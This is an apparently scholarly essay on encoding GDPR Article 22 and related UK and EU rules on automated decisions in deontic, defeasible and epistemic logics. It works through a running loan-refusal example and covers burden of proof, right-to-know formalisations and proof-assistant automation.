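Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe how the program proves a conclusion. The procedure resembles an argument between two sides:

1. Find a rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions all hold.
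2. Find every rule that supports the opposite.
3. Rebut each opposing rule, either by showing that one of its conditions does not hold or by finding a stronger rule that supports the conclusion and applies.

In one encoding of part of an Australian consumer code, a telecoms company must not close a complaint, but may close it if the customer consents. If the customer has consented, both rules apply and the permission overrides the ban. Otherwise, only the ban applies. The encoder doesn't need to add "unless the customer consents" to the ban, but does need to encode the ban itself, which is easy to forget when the code's text focuses on the exceptions. If two opposing rules apply and neither has priority, the program proves neither conclusion.

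### Article 22 as numbered rules

In the encoding below, *Automate(d)* means that the controller takes decision *d* by solely automated means. The rule numbers follow the article's paragraphs.

```
R1   Significant(d)                            ⇒ [F] Automate(d)
R2a  Contract(d)                               ⇒ [P] Automate(d)
R2b  SuitableLaw(d)                            ⇒ [P] Automate(d)
R2c  Consent(d)                                ⇒ [P] Automate(d)
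R3a  Significant(d), Automate(d), Contract(d)  ⇒ [O] ReviewOnRequest(d)
R3c  Significant(d), Automate(d), Consent(d)   ⇒ [O] ReviewOnRequest(d)
R4   Barred(d)                                 ⇒ [F] Automate(d)
R4a  SpecialData(d)                            ⇒ Barred(d)
R4b  DataConsent(d), Safeguards(d)             ⇒ ¬Barred(d)
R4c  PublicInterestLaw(d), Safeguards(d)       ⇒ ¬Barred(d)

Ranking:  R2a, R2b, R2c > R1      R4 > R2a, R2b, R2c      R4b, R4c > R4a
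```

*Consent* means explicit consent to the automated decision, and *DataConsent* means explicit consent to the use of sensitive data such as health records. *SuitableLaw* covers only laws with suitable safeguards. Since the SCHUFA judgment, those safeguards must include human intervention.

Paragraph 4 needs the extra predicate *Barred* so that consent to the use of health data removes the obstacle in that paragraph, while the decision still needs an exception from paragraph 2. A simpler encoding would let this consent permit the automated decision directly, but it would make the ranking of the rules circular. The new permission would have to outrank R4, or it could never lift the limit in paragraph 4. It would also have to rank below R1, because consent to the use of health data does not replace the contract, law or consent exception in paragraph 2. Since R4 outranks R2a and R2a outranks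 R1, every rule in the circle would outrank itself, which defeasible logics normally rule out.

### Two results for Ana's loan

Suppose first that the contract exception covers Ana's refusal. The facts are *Significant(r)*, *Automate(r)* and *Contract(r)*. R2a supports the conclusion that the lender could automate the decision. R1 and R4 support the opposite conclusion. R1 applies, but R2a outranks it. R4 doesn't apply, because the lender used no sensitive data and nothing else makes *Barred(r)* true. The program therefore proves *[P] Automate(r)*. R3a also applies and no rule opposes it, so the program proves *[O] ReviewOnRequest(r)*. The refusal was lawful, and the lender owed Ana a review when she asked.

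Without *Contract(r)*, R1 still applies and the conditions of all three permissions fail, so the program proves *[F] Automate(r)*. *Automate(r)* is among the facts, so the lender has broken the ban. However, R3a no longer applies, so the program derives no duty to provide a review. A search for counterexamples would find this gap in paragraph 3.

An error over sensitive data produces a different result. If the contract exception applies but the lender's system used Ana's health records without her consent, R4 outranks R2a and the refusal is unlawful. The conditions of R3a still hold, so the lender owes Ana a review of a decision it should not have made. This follows the wording of paragraph 3, which covers decisions necessary for a contract without requiring that they also comply with paragraph 4. An encoder who thinks that only lawful decisions should carry a right to review could add *[P]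 Automate(d)* to the conditions of R3a, and Ana would then lose the review in this case too.

All these results depend on facts that the logic cannot check. In the robot experiment, Waldner and colleagues tested a version of the robot that rejected every action it predicted would be illegal, but it kept the cube out of the forbidden cell in only 64.7% of runs. Errors in perceiving and predicting the cube's position meant that the legal rules were applied to false facts. Adding a safety margin for this uncertainty raised the figure to 88.7%. For Ana, the corresponding risk is that the lender enters *Contract(r)* for every refusal without asking whether automation was necessary.

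### A second duty, or a condition?

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises when someone breaches another obligation. The robot must keep the cube out of the centre cell, but if the cube is already there, the robot must move it to the nearest legal cell. Waldner and colleagues write this with the sign ⊗, which means "and if that fails":

```
cube ⇒ [O] ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4)
```

In one experiment, a rule changed partway through a run and put the robot in violation. The second duty brought it back into compliance without reducing its success at the task.

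Human intervention can look like a duty of this kind. The controller should not leave important decisions to a machine, and if it does, it must at least let a person review them. An encoder who read Article 22 in this way would write:

```
Significant(d) ⇒ [O] ¬Automate(d) ⊗ ReviewOnRequest(d)
```

In this encoding, the duty to provide a review arises only if the controller breaches the first duty. When the contract exception applies, there is no breach, so the controller has no duty to provide a review. But paragraph 3 grants a review when the contract or consent exception makes automation lawful.

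Alternatively, the availability of a review could be a condition of the permission itself. The controller could then automate the decision only if a review was available:

```
Contract(d), ReviewAvailable(d) ⇒ [P] Automate(d)
```

R3a is different again, because it makes the review a separate duty that comes with the contract exception. The three encodings give different reports on the lender:

| Facts | Contrary-to-duty | Condition of the permission | Separate duty (R3a) |
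|---|---|---|---|
| Contract exception, review available | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Contract exception, no review available | No violation | Unlawful refusal | Lawful refusal, missing review |
| No exception, review available | Unlawful refusal, then repaired | Unlawful refusal | Unlawful refusal |
| No exception, no review available | Unlawful refusal, missing review | Unlawful refusal | Unlawful refusal |

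The second row is enough to reject the contrary-to-duty encoding. It resembles the Foodinho case, where the Italian authority imposed a fine but a checker built on that encoding would have reported no violation.

It is harder to choose between the other two readings, which treat the safeguards as a condition of the exception or as a separate duty. Paragraph 2(b) includes suitable safeguards in the exception for decisions that a law authorises, so they are clearly a condition there. For contract and consent, a separate paragraph says that the controller "shall" provide them. That difference favours reading them as a separate duty. However, Recital 71 supports reading them as a condition, since it makes permitted automated decisions subject to safeguards in every case.

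If the review is a separate duty and 40 seconds was not enough, the lender owes Ana a proper review, and the refusal stands in the meantime. If a genuine review is a condition of the contract exception and the lender's employees always confirm refusals after a glance, the lender had no permission to automate. Every significant refusal that relied on the exception would be unlawful, including those of applicants who never asked for a review.

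### A ban or a right to refuse?

R1 treats paragraph 1 as a ban. But the paragraph is worded as a right "not to be subject to" certain decisions, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the data subject has to invoke it. The 1995 directive used similar words, which Austria, Belgium, Finland and Germany implemented as bans and the United Kingdom implemented as a right to object.

In *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) review the arguments and conclude that paragraph 1 creates a right that people must invoke. They acknowledge that most scholars thought otherwise, as did one Austrian and two Dutch courts, though the courts did not explain why.

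The wording of Article 22 supports those who read it as a right rather than a ban. So does its position in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject", since the GDPR has another chapter for general principles. They also rely on Articles 13 and 14, which require controllers to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)". They argue that it would be odd to require information about something the law forbids. A defender of the ban could reply that the duty covers only the decisions that paragraph 2 permits, but Articles 13 and 14 do not mention paragraph 2.

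The best argument for reading paragraph 1 as a ban is the exception for consent. If automated decisions were lawful until someone objected, people who were happy with them could say nothing, and the exception would have no purpose. Thouvenin and colleagues call this a "powerful argument" against their own view, that paragraph 1 is a right to refuse. They have a better answer to the objection that such a right would make paragraph 3 redundant. On their reading, paragraph 1 lets people demand a human decision when no exception applies, and paragraph 3 gives them a human review when one does, so the two never overlap.

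Defenders of a ban also cite the law enforcement directive, which expressly prohibits such decisions, and argue that the two laws should be consistent. Thouvenin and colleagues conclude instead that the EU chose different words because it meant something different.

They give most weight to the AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. It would allow most AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, so they doubt that the GDPR bans the decisions such systems make. This seems less persuasive than their points about the text, because one law can allow companies to sell and use credit-scoring systems while another limits the decisions those companies may make without a person. They also argue that a choice between a human and a machine respects people's autonomy better than a ban does. That depends on people knowing they have the choice, and Ana did not know for the first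 eight days.

In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the CJEU came down on the side of a ban that applies without anyone invoking it. Some later writing still treats the question as open, but a program that checks compliance with EU law should follow the Court and use R1. The other reading would need different rules:

```
Q1  Significant(d), Automate(d), Objects(d)  ⇒ [O] HumanDecision(d)
Q2  Contract(d)                              ⇒ [P] ¬HumanDecision(d)

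Ranking:  Q2 > Q1     (with similar rules for law and consent)
```

If the contract exception covers Ana's refusal, then under both readings the refusal was lawful and paragraph 3 entitles her to a review. If no exception applies, then under R1 the lender broke the law on 1 March, and nothing its employee did on 2 April could change that. Under Q1, the lender did nothing wrong by sending the refusal, but Ana's request of 10 March would probably count as an objection, and the lender would then have to let a person decide her application. Whether it complied would depend on whether a person decided the application in those 40 seconds.

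The difference grows with the number of applicants. Suppose the lender automatically refuses 10,000 people without a valid exception, and 50 of them object. Under R1 the lender commits 10,000 violations, while under Q1 it commits at most 50, and none if employees properly decide those 50 applications.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules are not retroactive, so a program must check the date of a decision to choose which rules to apply. A UK lender's refusal of a loan on 1 February 2026 falls under the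 old Article 22, while a refusal on 1 March falls under the new articles.

Article 22A defines the terms, and the next two articles contain the main rules:

```
U1   Significant(d), SpecialData(d)        ⇒ [F] Automate(d)           22B(1)
U2   AllDataConsented(d)                   ⇒ [P] Automate(d)           22B(2)
U3a  Contract(d), PublicInterest(d)        ⇒ [P] Automate(d)           22B(3)
U3b  Law(d), PublicInterest(d)             ⇒ [P] Automate(d)           22B(3)
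U4   Significant(d), ListedInterest(d)     ⇒ [F] Automate(d)           22B(4)
U5   Significant(d), Automate(d)           ⇒ [O] ReviewOnRequest(d)    22C

Ranking:  U2, U3a, U3b > U1      U4 > U2, U3a, U3b
```

Only two bans remain, U1 and U4. U1 covers decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. It does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. U4 covers controllers that rely on a new legal basis for processing data, which the Act created for a list of recognised interests. U4 has no exceptions, so it has to outrank the permissions. Otherwise, the program would reach no conclusion about a decision that met the conditions of both U2 and U4.

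Neither ban covers the lender's decision to refuse Ana, assuming that it used no sensitive data and relied on an ordinary legal basis. No rule expressly permits the lender to automate the decision, but it could do so because no rule forbade it, and the automation didn't have to be necessary for the contract. U5 then entitles Ana to a review. It applies to every significant automated decision, lawful or not, so it closes the gap in paragraph 3 of the EU version. A British applicant whose lender unlawfully used health data can still demand that a person look at the result.

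The Act makes human review a condition of an exemption for the police. A force may withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but only if it reconsiders the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable" and with meaningful human involvement. It must do this even if nobody requests it. A program can't confirm on the day of the decision that this condition has been met, because the reconsideration hasn't happened yet. The program can only report that the exemption is provisional, and someone has to judge when the police have waited too long.

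Article 22D lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. A regulation might provide that refusing credit below £500 does not have a similarly significant effect. An encoder could then use a strict rule instead of an argument about precedents. But anyone refused credit below £500 would lose the right to a review, unless the refusal had a legal effect.

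### The European Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, included the proposed wording in a February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Under that wording, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies.

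This would end the argument about whether people have to invoke paragraph 1. "May … only where" means that everything outside the exceptions is forbidden, and R1 and R2 already produce that result. The larger change is inside the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Ana's argument is that the lender could employ people to read applications. An encoder who accepts it under the present law needs a further rule:

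```
HumanAlternative(d) ⇒ ¬Contract(d)
```

The proposal would delete that rule. The lender would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, but it could rely on the exception even if a human could make the decision. The accompanying recital keeps a narrower comparison, among automated methods only. If several work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

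The draft also contains a broken cross-reference that a program could easily find. It replaces paragraphs 1 and 2 with a single new paragraph 1, and the exceptions become points (a) to (c) of that paragraph. Paragraph 3 is unchanged and still grants human intervention in the cases in "points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", which would no longer exist. A judge would almost certainly read the reference as meaning the new paragraph 1, but a program that followed it literally would find no case in which anyone had the right to human intervention.

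The following table applies all four sets of rules to the same facts. The lender could have asked employees to read the applications, it used no sensitive data, and neither consent nor a special law covers the decision. The first two rows assume that a court accepts Ana's argument about necessity.

| Rules | Refusal on 1 March | Human review or decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, read as a ban | Unlawful | Paragraph 3 does not require one |
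| GDPR, read as a right to invoke | Lawful | A person must decide once Ana objects |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Lawful | Review owed on request |
| Commission's proposal | Probably lawful | Review owed on request, if courts correct the reference |

The first row looks worst for Ana in the last column, but she could complain to the regulator or sue over the refusal itself. Under the UK rules, the review is her main remaining protection.

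The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The governments rejected or changed some parts of the Commission's package. For example, White reports that they decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. They may also have changed the Commission's version of Article 22, so an encoder should take the wording from the Council's mandate, document 14756/26, rather than from the proposal.

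The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and it cannot negotiate a final text with the Council until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The present Article 22 continues to apply until the new law takes effect.

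### Who has to prove what

The derivations so far assumed that everyone knew the facts. In a real dispute, Ana might suspect that no person read her application while the lender insisted that someone did, and the records might not show who is right. A court still has to decide, so it asks which side had to prove the point.

Some legal programs use the difference between a rule and its exceptions to assign the burden of proof. PROLEG, which Ken Satoh and colleagues wrote in the programming language Prolog, implements a Japanese theory of how judges decide cases with incomplete information. Broadly, the party who relies on a rule has to prove its conditions, and the other party has to prove any exception. *PYTHEN* (Nguyen and Satoh, 2026) presents a version for Python, a more widely used language. In one of its examples, a contract is voidable if the person who signed it was a minor or mentally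 incapable, unless the contract was for necessities. Someone who wants to escape the contract has to prove their age or incapacity, and the other side has to prove that the goods were necessities.

A PYTHEN rule names its conclusion, lists the conditions and says whether all of them or any one of them must hold. A separate list contains the exceptions. The program works backwards from the conclusion and treats anything that it cannot derive as false. Here are two ways to encode the ban in Article 22:

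```
Version A
  "p":          "automation_unlawful"
  "op":         "ALL"
  "conditions": ["significant_effect", "solely_automated"]
  "exceptions": ["contract", "suitable_law", "consent"]

Version B
  "p":          "automation_unlawful"
  "op":         "ALL"
  "conditions": ["significant_effect"]
  "exceptions": ["human_involvement", "contract", "suitable_law", "consent"]
```

When the facts are known, the two versions always agree. Suppose instead that the refusal had a significant effect, no other exception applies, and nobody can prove whether an employee took part. Version A makes *solely_automated* a condition of the rule. The program cannot derive it, so it treats the condition as false and Ana loses. Version B makes *human_involvement* an exception instead. The program cannot derive that either, so the exception fails and the lender loses.

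An exception can have its own exceptions, so PYTHEN can also handle paragraph 4. The encoder writes a rule for *contract* and lists the use of barred data as an exception to it. The program checks exceptions first, which saves time but can produce an unhelpful explanation. If the contract exception applies, the program stops, and its explanation may not include whether a person took part. Nguyen and Satoh point out that other orders give the same result, so a designer who wants fuller explanations can change the order without changing the rules.

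Article 22 does not specify which version is right. The lender is the natural party to prove the contract exception, since it relies on the exception and knows why it automated the decision. Article 7 of the GDPR expressly requires the controller to be able to demonstrate consent. It is less clear who must prove whether a human was involved. The absence of human involvement is part of the definition of a solely automated decision, and courts commonly expect claimants to prove the elements of their claim, which supports version A.

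The GDPR's principle of accountability favors version B. Under Article 5(2), controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the regulation's basic principles, which include lawful processing. The lender also has the records to show who opened the file and what that person could change, whereas Ana cannot search those records and would have to prove that something did not happen. The UK definition also fits version B, because it defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A program that counts unproven facts as false would then treat the decision as automated until the lender proved otherwise.

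Version B therefore seems the better default for a program that checks controllers, though the burden of proof in court may depend on national procedure and on whether the case concerns damages or a fine. The program should also report when its answer rests on a missing fact. PYTHEN's list of facts does not distinguish "the lender did not prove that anyone took part" from "nobody took part".

Even with the burden of proof on the lender, the program needs a standard of evidence. PYTHEN treats *human_involvement* as true once someone adds it to the list of facts, and a lender could add it for every refusal on the grounds that an employee posts the letters. Ana would also have to raise the issue, and the letter she received on 1 March gave her no reason to.

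## Knowing that a decision was automated: the logic of the right to information

The lender refused Ana's application on 1 March. She had no particular reason to ask for a human review, because as far as she knew, an employee had read the application and turned it down. She learned on 9 March that the decision had been automated, but only because she had made an access request, which many unsuccessful applicants would never think to do.

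Article 22 does not require people to know that a decision was automated before they ask for a review. Ana could have asked the lender for one as soon as she got the refusal. But people rarely ask for a remedy unless they have reason to think they qualify, so in practice the right to human intervention depends on other articles of the GDPR, which require controllers to tell people about automated decisions.

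### What the controller has to disclose

Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three list the same information about decisions under Article 22: the existence of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences for the person.

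Article 13 requires the controller to provide this information when it collects the data, so a loan applicant should get it with the application form, before there is any decision to challenge. A lender might put a sentence about automated assessments in its privacy notice and never mention the subject again. None of the three articles expressly requires the lender to say in a refusal letter that a machine made the decision. The UK's new Article 22C goes further by requiring safeguards that include telling people about the automated decisions the controller has made about them.

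In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained how much a controller must disclose about the logic of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment. The agency refused to reveal more, citing trade secrecy.

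The Austrian court's expert thought that the agency should disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores, so that CK could check the result. The CJEU instead requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would do that. It might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the actual profiling produced a different result from the one the agency reported to her, the agency has to explain that too.

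The Court based this on Article 22(3). People cannot properly express their point of view or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The judgment does not mention human intervention here, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it, since a reviewer can do little with a request that does not identify a possible mistake.

Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right. A controller that relies on one has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

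Ana's lender told her on 9 March that the refusal was automated, but Article 15 required it to tell her more. If the lender had added that it would have approved her with €200 more in monthly income, she would have known whether her payslip was worth sending.

### Epistemic logic

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, represents what people know by the possibilities they can rule out. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Ann and Bob each hold a card that is either red or white, and each knows only the colour of their own. This gives four possible worlds, one for each combination of colours. If both cards are red, Ann can rule out the two worlds in which hers is white, but she cannot tell the other two apart.

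An agent knows something if it is true in every world that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Let *K(φ)* mean that Ana knows φ, where φ stands for any statement, and let *auto* mean that her refusal was solely automated. Until 9 March, Ana could not distinguish a world in which a machine refused her from one in which an employee did, so *K(auto)* was false. If the other conditions of Article 22(3) hold in both worlds, it follows that she did not know she had a right to a review:

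```
Review ↔ auto      in every world that Ana considers possible
¬K(auto)           she cannot rule out that a person decided
therefore:         ¬K(Review)
```

Combining knowledge with duties leads to Åqvist's paradox. Suppose the lender ought to ensure that Ana knows the refusal was unlawful. Nobody can know something false, so if Ana knows this, the refusal was unlawful. In standard deontic logic, if something ought to be true, then everything it implies ought to be true as well, so it would follow that the refusal ought to be unlawful.

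One way to avoid the problem is to state the duty as letting Ana know *whether* the refusal was unlawful, which does not imply either answer. Li's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Epistemic Rights* (2025), instead changes the meaning of the operators so that the duty covers Ana's learning that the refusal was unlawful, but not the unlawfulness itself.

### Six versions of a right to know

Markovich and Roy show in *Formalizing the Right to Know* that even a simple right of this kind has at least six possible translations. Their example is the right of expectant parents to learn from a doctor whether their fetus is ill. In the versions below, Ana replaces the parents and the lender replaces the doctor. *O(x)* means that the lender owes it to Ana that *x*, and *O(x / y)* means that it owes her *x* given *y*. *E* means that the lender sees to it that something is the case.

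```
Whether:      O( E( K(auto) ∨ K(¬auto) ) )
Conditional:  O( E K(auto) / auto )  ∧  O( E K(¬auto) / ¬auto )
Wide-scope:   O( auto → E K(auto) )  ∧  O( ¬auto → E K(¬auto) )
```

*Whether* requires the lender to ensure that Ana knows whether the decision was automated. *Conditional* contains one duty that applies if it was automated and another that applies if it was not. *Wide-scope* puts the condition inside the duty, so the lender can comply with its first half either by informing Ana or by not automating the decision.

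The other three versions have the same structure but replace *E* with particular acts of informing, such as sending a letter. While *E* covers only the result, these versions let an encoder specify what must be true before someone can perform the act. For instance, a doctor may be able to tell parents that the fetus is ill only if she knows that the relevant test was positive.

With *E*, *Conditional* implies *Wide-scope*, but neither implies *Whether* unless we also assume that anyone who brings about a result also brings about its weaker consequences. Under that assumption, a lender that ensures Ana knows the refusal was automated also ensures that she knows whether it was. If we replace *E* with acts, *Whether* and *Wide-scope* are equivalent, and *Conditional* is stronger than both.

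The choice between *Conditional* and *Wide-scope* affects Ana if the contract exception does not apply and the lender owed it to her not to automate the decision. Under *Conditional*, we consider only the worlds in which the lender automated the refusal. In the best of those, Ana knows that it was automated, so the lender has to tell her. Under *Wide-scope*, we consider the best worlds overall. In all of them the lender obeys the ban, a person decides, and Ana knows that a person decided. A program would therefore derive a duty to ensure that Ana knows a person refused her, which the lender cannot fulfil because no person did. Markovich and Roy note that wide-scope formulas generally handle contrary-to-duty cases poorly. This problem does not arise if the automation was lawful.

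*Whether* avoids this mistake, but even if the refusal was in fact automated, a program cannot use *Whether* to derive a specific duty to tell Ana so. In *Cause of Action and the Right to Know*, Markovich and Roy study a close variant of the formula in connection with a Texas bill that would have stopped parents from suing doctors who failed to warn them about a fetus's illness. They prove that the specific duty follows once the fact is legally settled, for example by a court ruling.

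They also consider a duty that arises only if the doctor knows the answer. Suppose Ana's lender wrongly believes that the employee who posts the letters makes the decisions. Under *Conditional*, the lender would still have to tell her that the refusal was automated, but under a duty that depended on its knowledge, it would not. Articles 13 to 15 contain no such condition, so *Conditional* fits them better. Adding the condition would also reward lenders for not examining their procedures.

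Under all of these versions, the duty is unfulfilled until Ana knows. The lender would be in breach even if it had disclosed its use of automated decisions on page 14 of a privacy notice that she never opened. Markovich and Roy mention an alternative, which is a duty to make information available. Article 13 is closer to this, since it requires controllers to provide information but not to ensure that anyone reads it. But Article 12 requires the information to be "easily accessible", and a disclosure on page 14 may not meet that requirement.

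### What happens when Ana asks

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise without a request, while the duty in Article 15 arises when someone asks. Li and Markovich (2025), in *A Dynamic Logic of the Right to Know*, present a logic called LRK for the second situation. A receiver asks questions and a sender answers them, always truthfully. The model contains the following elements:

- the worlds that the receiver cannot tell apart;
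- the questions that the receiver is entitled to have answered;
- the "ideal" states of knowledge for the receiver, meaning those that comply with the rules.

If the receiver is entitled to an answer, asking the question removes every ideal state that leaves it open. The sender then has to announce whatever the receiver knows in all the ideal states that further announcements could still reach. For Ana, let *human* be the world in which a person refused her:

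```
Before she asks:   ideal states  {auto}, {auto, human}    no duty to tell her
After she asks:    ideal state   {auto}                   duty to tell her
```

At first, the rules allow Ana either to know that the refusal was automated or to remain unsure. Once she asks, they no longer allow her to remain unsure, and the lender can comply only by telling her.

Under these definitions, the sender is always obliged to announce what the receiver already knows. A program using LRK would therefore report that the lender must still tell Ana something it has already told her. Li and Markovich acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive and offer a second operator, which counts an announcement as obligatory only if the receiver does not yet know its content. A compliance checker would need the second operator, because with the first it could never mark a request as fulfilled.

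*From Knowledge to Action* (Li, Aucher and colleagues, 2025) develops a related logic of permitted and obligatory announcements for duties to inform people even when they don't ask. It distinguishes announcements that are necessary for compliance from those that are sufficient. Under Article 13, telling applicants that decisions are automated is necessary but not sufficient, because they must also be told about the logic of the decisions and their consequences.

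### Running the logic in a proof assistant

In *Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties*, presented at a 2025 conference, Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues automated LRK and tested it on an example from the GDPR. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write definitions and claims in the program's formal language, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. "HOL" stands for higher-order logic, which can make statements about functions and properties as well as individual things.

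Isabelle has no built-in notion of a right to know. The researchers added it by embedding, which means translating each LRK formula into higher-order logic. They followed LogiKEy, a method that arranges a project in layers: higher-order logic at the bottom, then a logic such as LRK, then the concepts of a legal field, and finally particular cases. In their embedding, a formula becomes a function that returns true or false. The translation of "the receiver knows φ" is:

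```
K(φ)   becomes   λ t q n w.  ∀v ( t w v → φ t q n v )
```

The sign λ introduces the inputs: *t*, which records the worlds the receiver cannot tell apart; *q*, which records the questions they may have answered; *n*, the ideal states; and *w*, the current world. The rest means that φ is true in every world *v* that the receiver cannot distinguish from *w*. An answer changes *t* and a question changes *n*, and the program evaluates the remainder of the formula with the changed input. The researchers proved that the translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in LRK exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic, given a few axioms. Existing provers can therefore reason about LRK without changes to their code.

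In the example, a company uses proprietary software that relies on "mechanism X" to process a person's data and choose which advertisements to show them. The person may know whether the company processes their data and whether it does so for advertising, but may not know whether the software uses mechanism X. For each possible right and duty, the researchers first ran Sledgehammer, a tool that searches for a proof. If it found none, they ran Nitpick, which searches for a counterexample.

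| Questions so far | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right to know about processing and purpose | Right to know about mechanism; duty to answer on any of the three |
| Processing | The same rights; duty to answer on processing | Right to know about mechanism; duty to answer on purpose and mechanism |
| Processing, purpose | The same rights; duty to answer on both | Right to know about mechanism; duty to answer on it |
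| Processing, mechanism | The same rights; duty to answer on processing | Right to know about mechanism; duty to answer on purpose and mechanism |

The tools proved twelve of the 24 statements and refuted the other twelve. A lawyer could have done the same by hand, because the example has only three facts and eight possible worlds, but a program can apply the same procedure to cases with too many combinations for that. Lawniczak and colleagues know of no earlier automation of a logic that can handle this kind of right.

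The results about mechanism X depend on the researchers' own assumption that the person may not know about it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which does not let a controller or a national law treat trade secrets as an automatic bar to disclosure. A more accurate model would include a regulator or court that sees the information and decides how much to pass on. LRK has only two agents, and Lawniczak and colleagues leave adding more agents, time and belief to future work.

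Belief matters because people sometimes receive false information. CK's score misleadingly appeared to show very good credit. LRK cannot represent a misleading answer like this one because it assumes that the sender tells the truth. An extended logic would have to distinguish what CK believed from what she knew.

### From an answer to a human review

The example in Isabelle involves no automated decision. To apply it to Ana, an encoder would have to add at least these rules, leaving out the conditions about significance and the exceptions:

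```
auto ∧ Asks(information)  →  O( E K(auto) )      Article 15
auto ∧ Asks(review)       →  O( E Review )       Article 22(3)
```

The rule for Article 22(3) needs a reviewer who examines a case and can change the outcome, but a sender in LRK can only make announcements.

Another obstacle is that a right to know in LRK exists in every possible world or in none. Ana's right to a review exists only in the worlds where a machine decided, so she could be unaware of it. Li and Markovich mention receivers who do not know their rights as a topic for later work.

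The form of Ana's request is also a problem, because LRK handles yes-or-no questions and she asked generally what data the lender held and how it used them. Somebody has to translate her letter into separate questions, including whether the refusal was automated, which she never asked in those words. Combining the questions can give the wrong result. In a May 2025 talk with the same title as the thesis, Li shows that if someone may know *p* but not *q*, asking whether both are true creates no duty to reveal *p*. Suppose Ana asked, "Was this automated, and did you use mechanism X?" If the mechanism is secret, the lender would not have to answer even the first part. Li suggests that combining LRK with the logic of announcements may solve this.

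Even with all these additions, a program that checked only the rule for Article 22(3) could give a misleading result. A lender that told nobody about its automated decisions would probably receive very few requests for review. If it received none, it would have no duties to violate, and it would pass the check because it had kept its customers ignorant. A checker therefore has to test the information duties for every automated decision, including those that nobody questioned.

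### Knowing without understanding

Suppose the lender sent Ana its complete scoring formula and all the data it had used. These imply exactly how much higher her income would have had to be for a different result. In standard epistemic logic, people know everything that follows from what they know, a feature called logical omniscience. A program using this logic would therefore derive that Ana knew what income she needed, even if she could not understand the formula. Under the CJEU's judgment, sending her a complex formula would not be enough.

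The logics described here can represent that the lender sent a statement and that Ana now knows it, but none of them can represent whether the wording was clear or the explanation short enough to follow. An encoder can add a predicate such as *Intelligible(e)* for an explanation *e*, but a person has to decide whether it holds, just as a person has to decide whether an effect is significant.

The Court's suggestion about changes in the data helps a little, because it turns a vague request for "the logic" into statements that a program can check. For example, a program can check whether an income €200 higher would have led to an approval by running the application through the lender's system again with the higher figure. This check doesn't show whether the statement helps Ana.

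People with legal training also struggle with explanations of automated decisions. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of computer-generated explanation for a credit decision. Some ranked the factors by their influence on the result, and others described a similar applicant who got a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study had only nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, and it did not test ordinary loan applicants. A lender could get more direct evidence by asking a sample of refused applicants what would have changed the result and counting how many answer correctly.

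## The request and the duty it creates

Ana asked the lender for a human review on 10 March. If the contract exception covers the lender's refusal, her request created a duty to provide that review. The GDPR uses the word "right" both for Ana's ability to create this duty and for what the lender then owes her. A program has to separate the two to distinguish a valid request that the lender ignored from a letter that never had any legal effect.

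### Hohfeld's eight positions

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld objected that lawyers used "right" for several relations without noticing. He distinguished four, each pairing one person's advantage with another's matching position.

| Relation | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and duty | One party must do something for the other | Once Ana has asked, she has a claim to a review and the lender has a duty to provide it |
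| Liberty and no-claim | One party has no duty to the other to act differently | After a proper review the lender is free to refuse again, because Ana has no claim to a loan |
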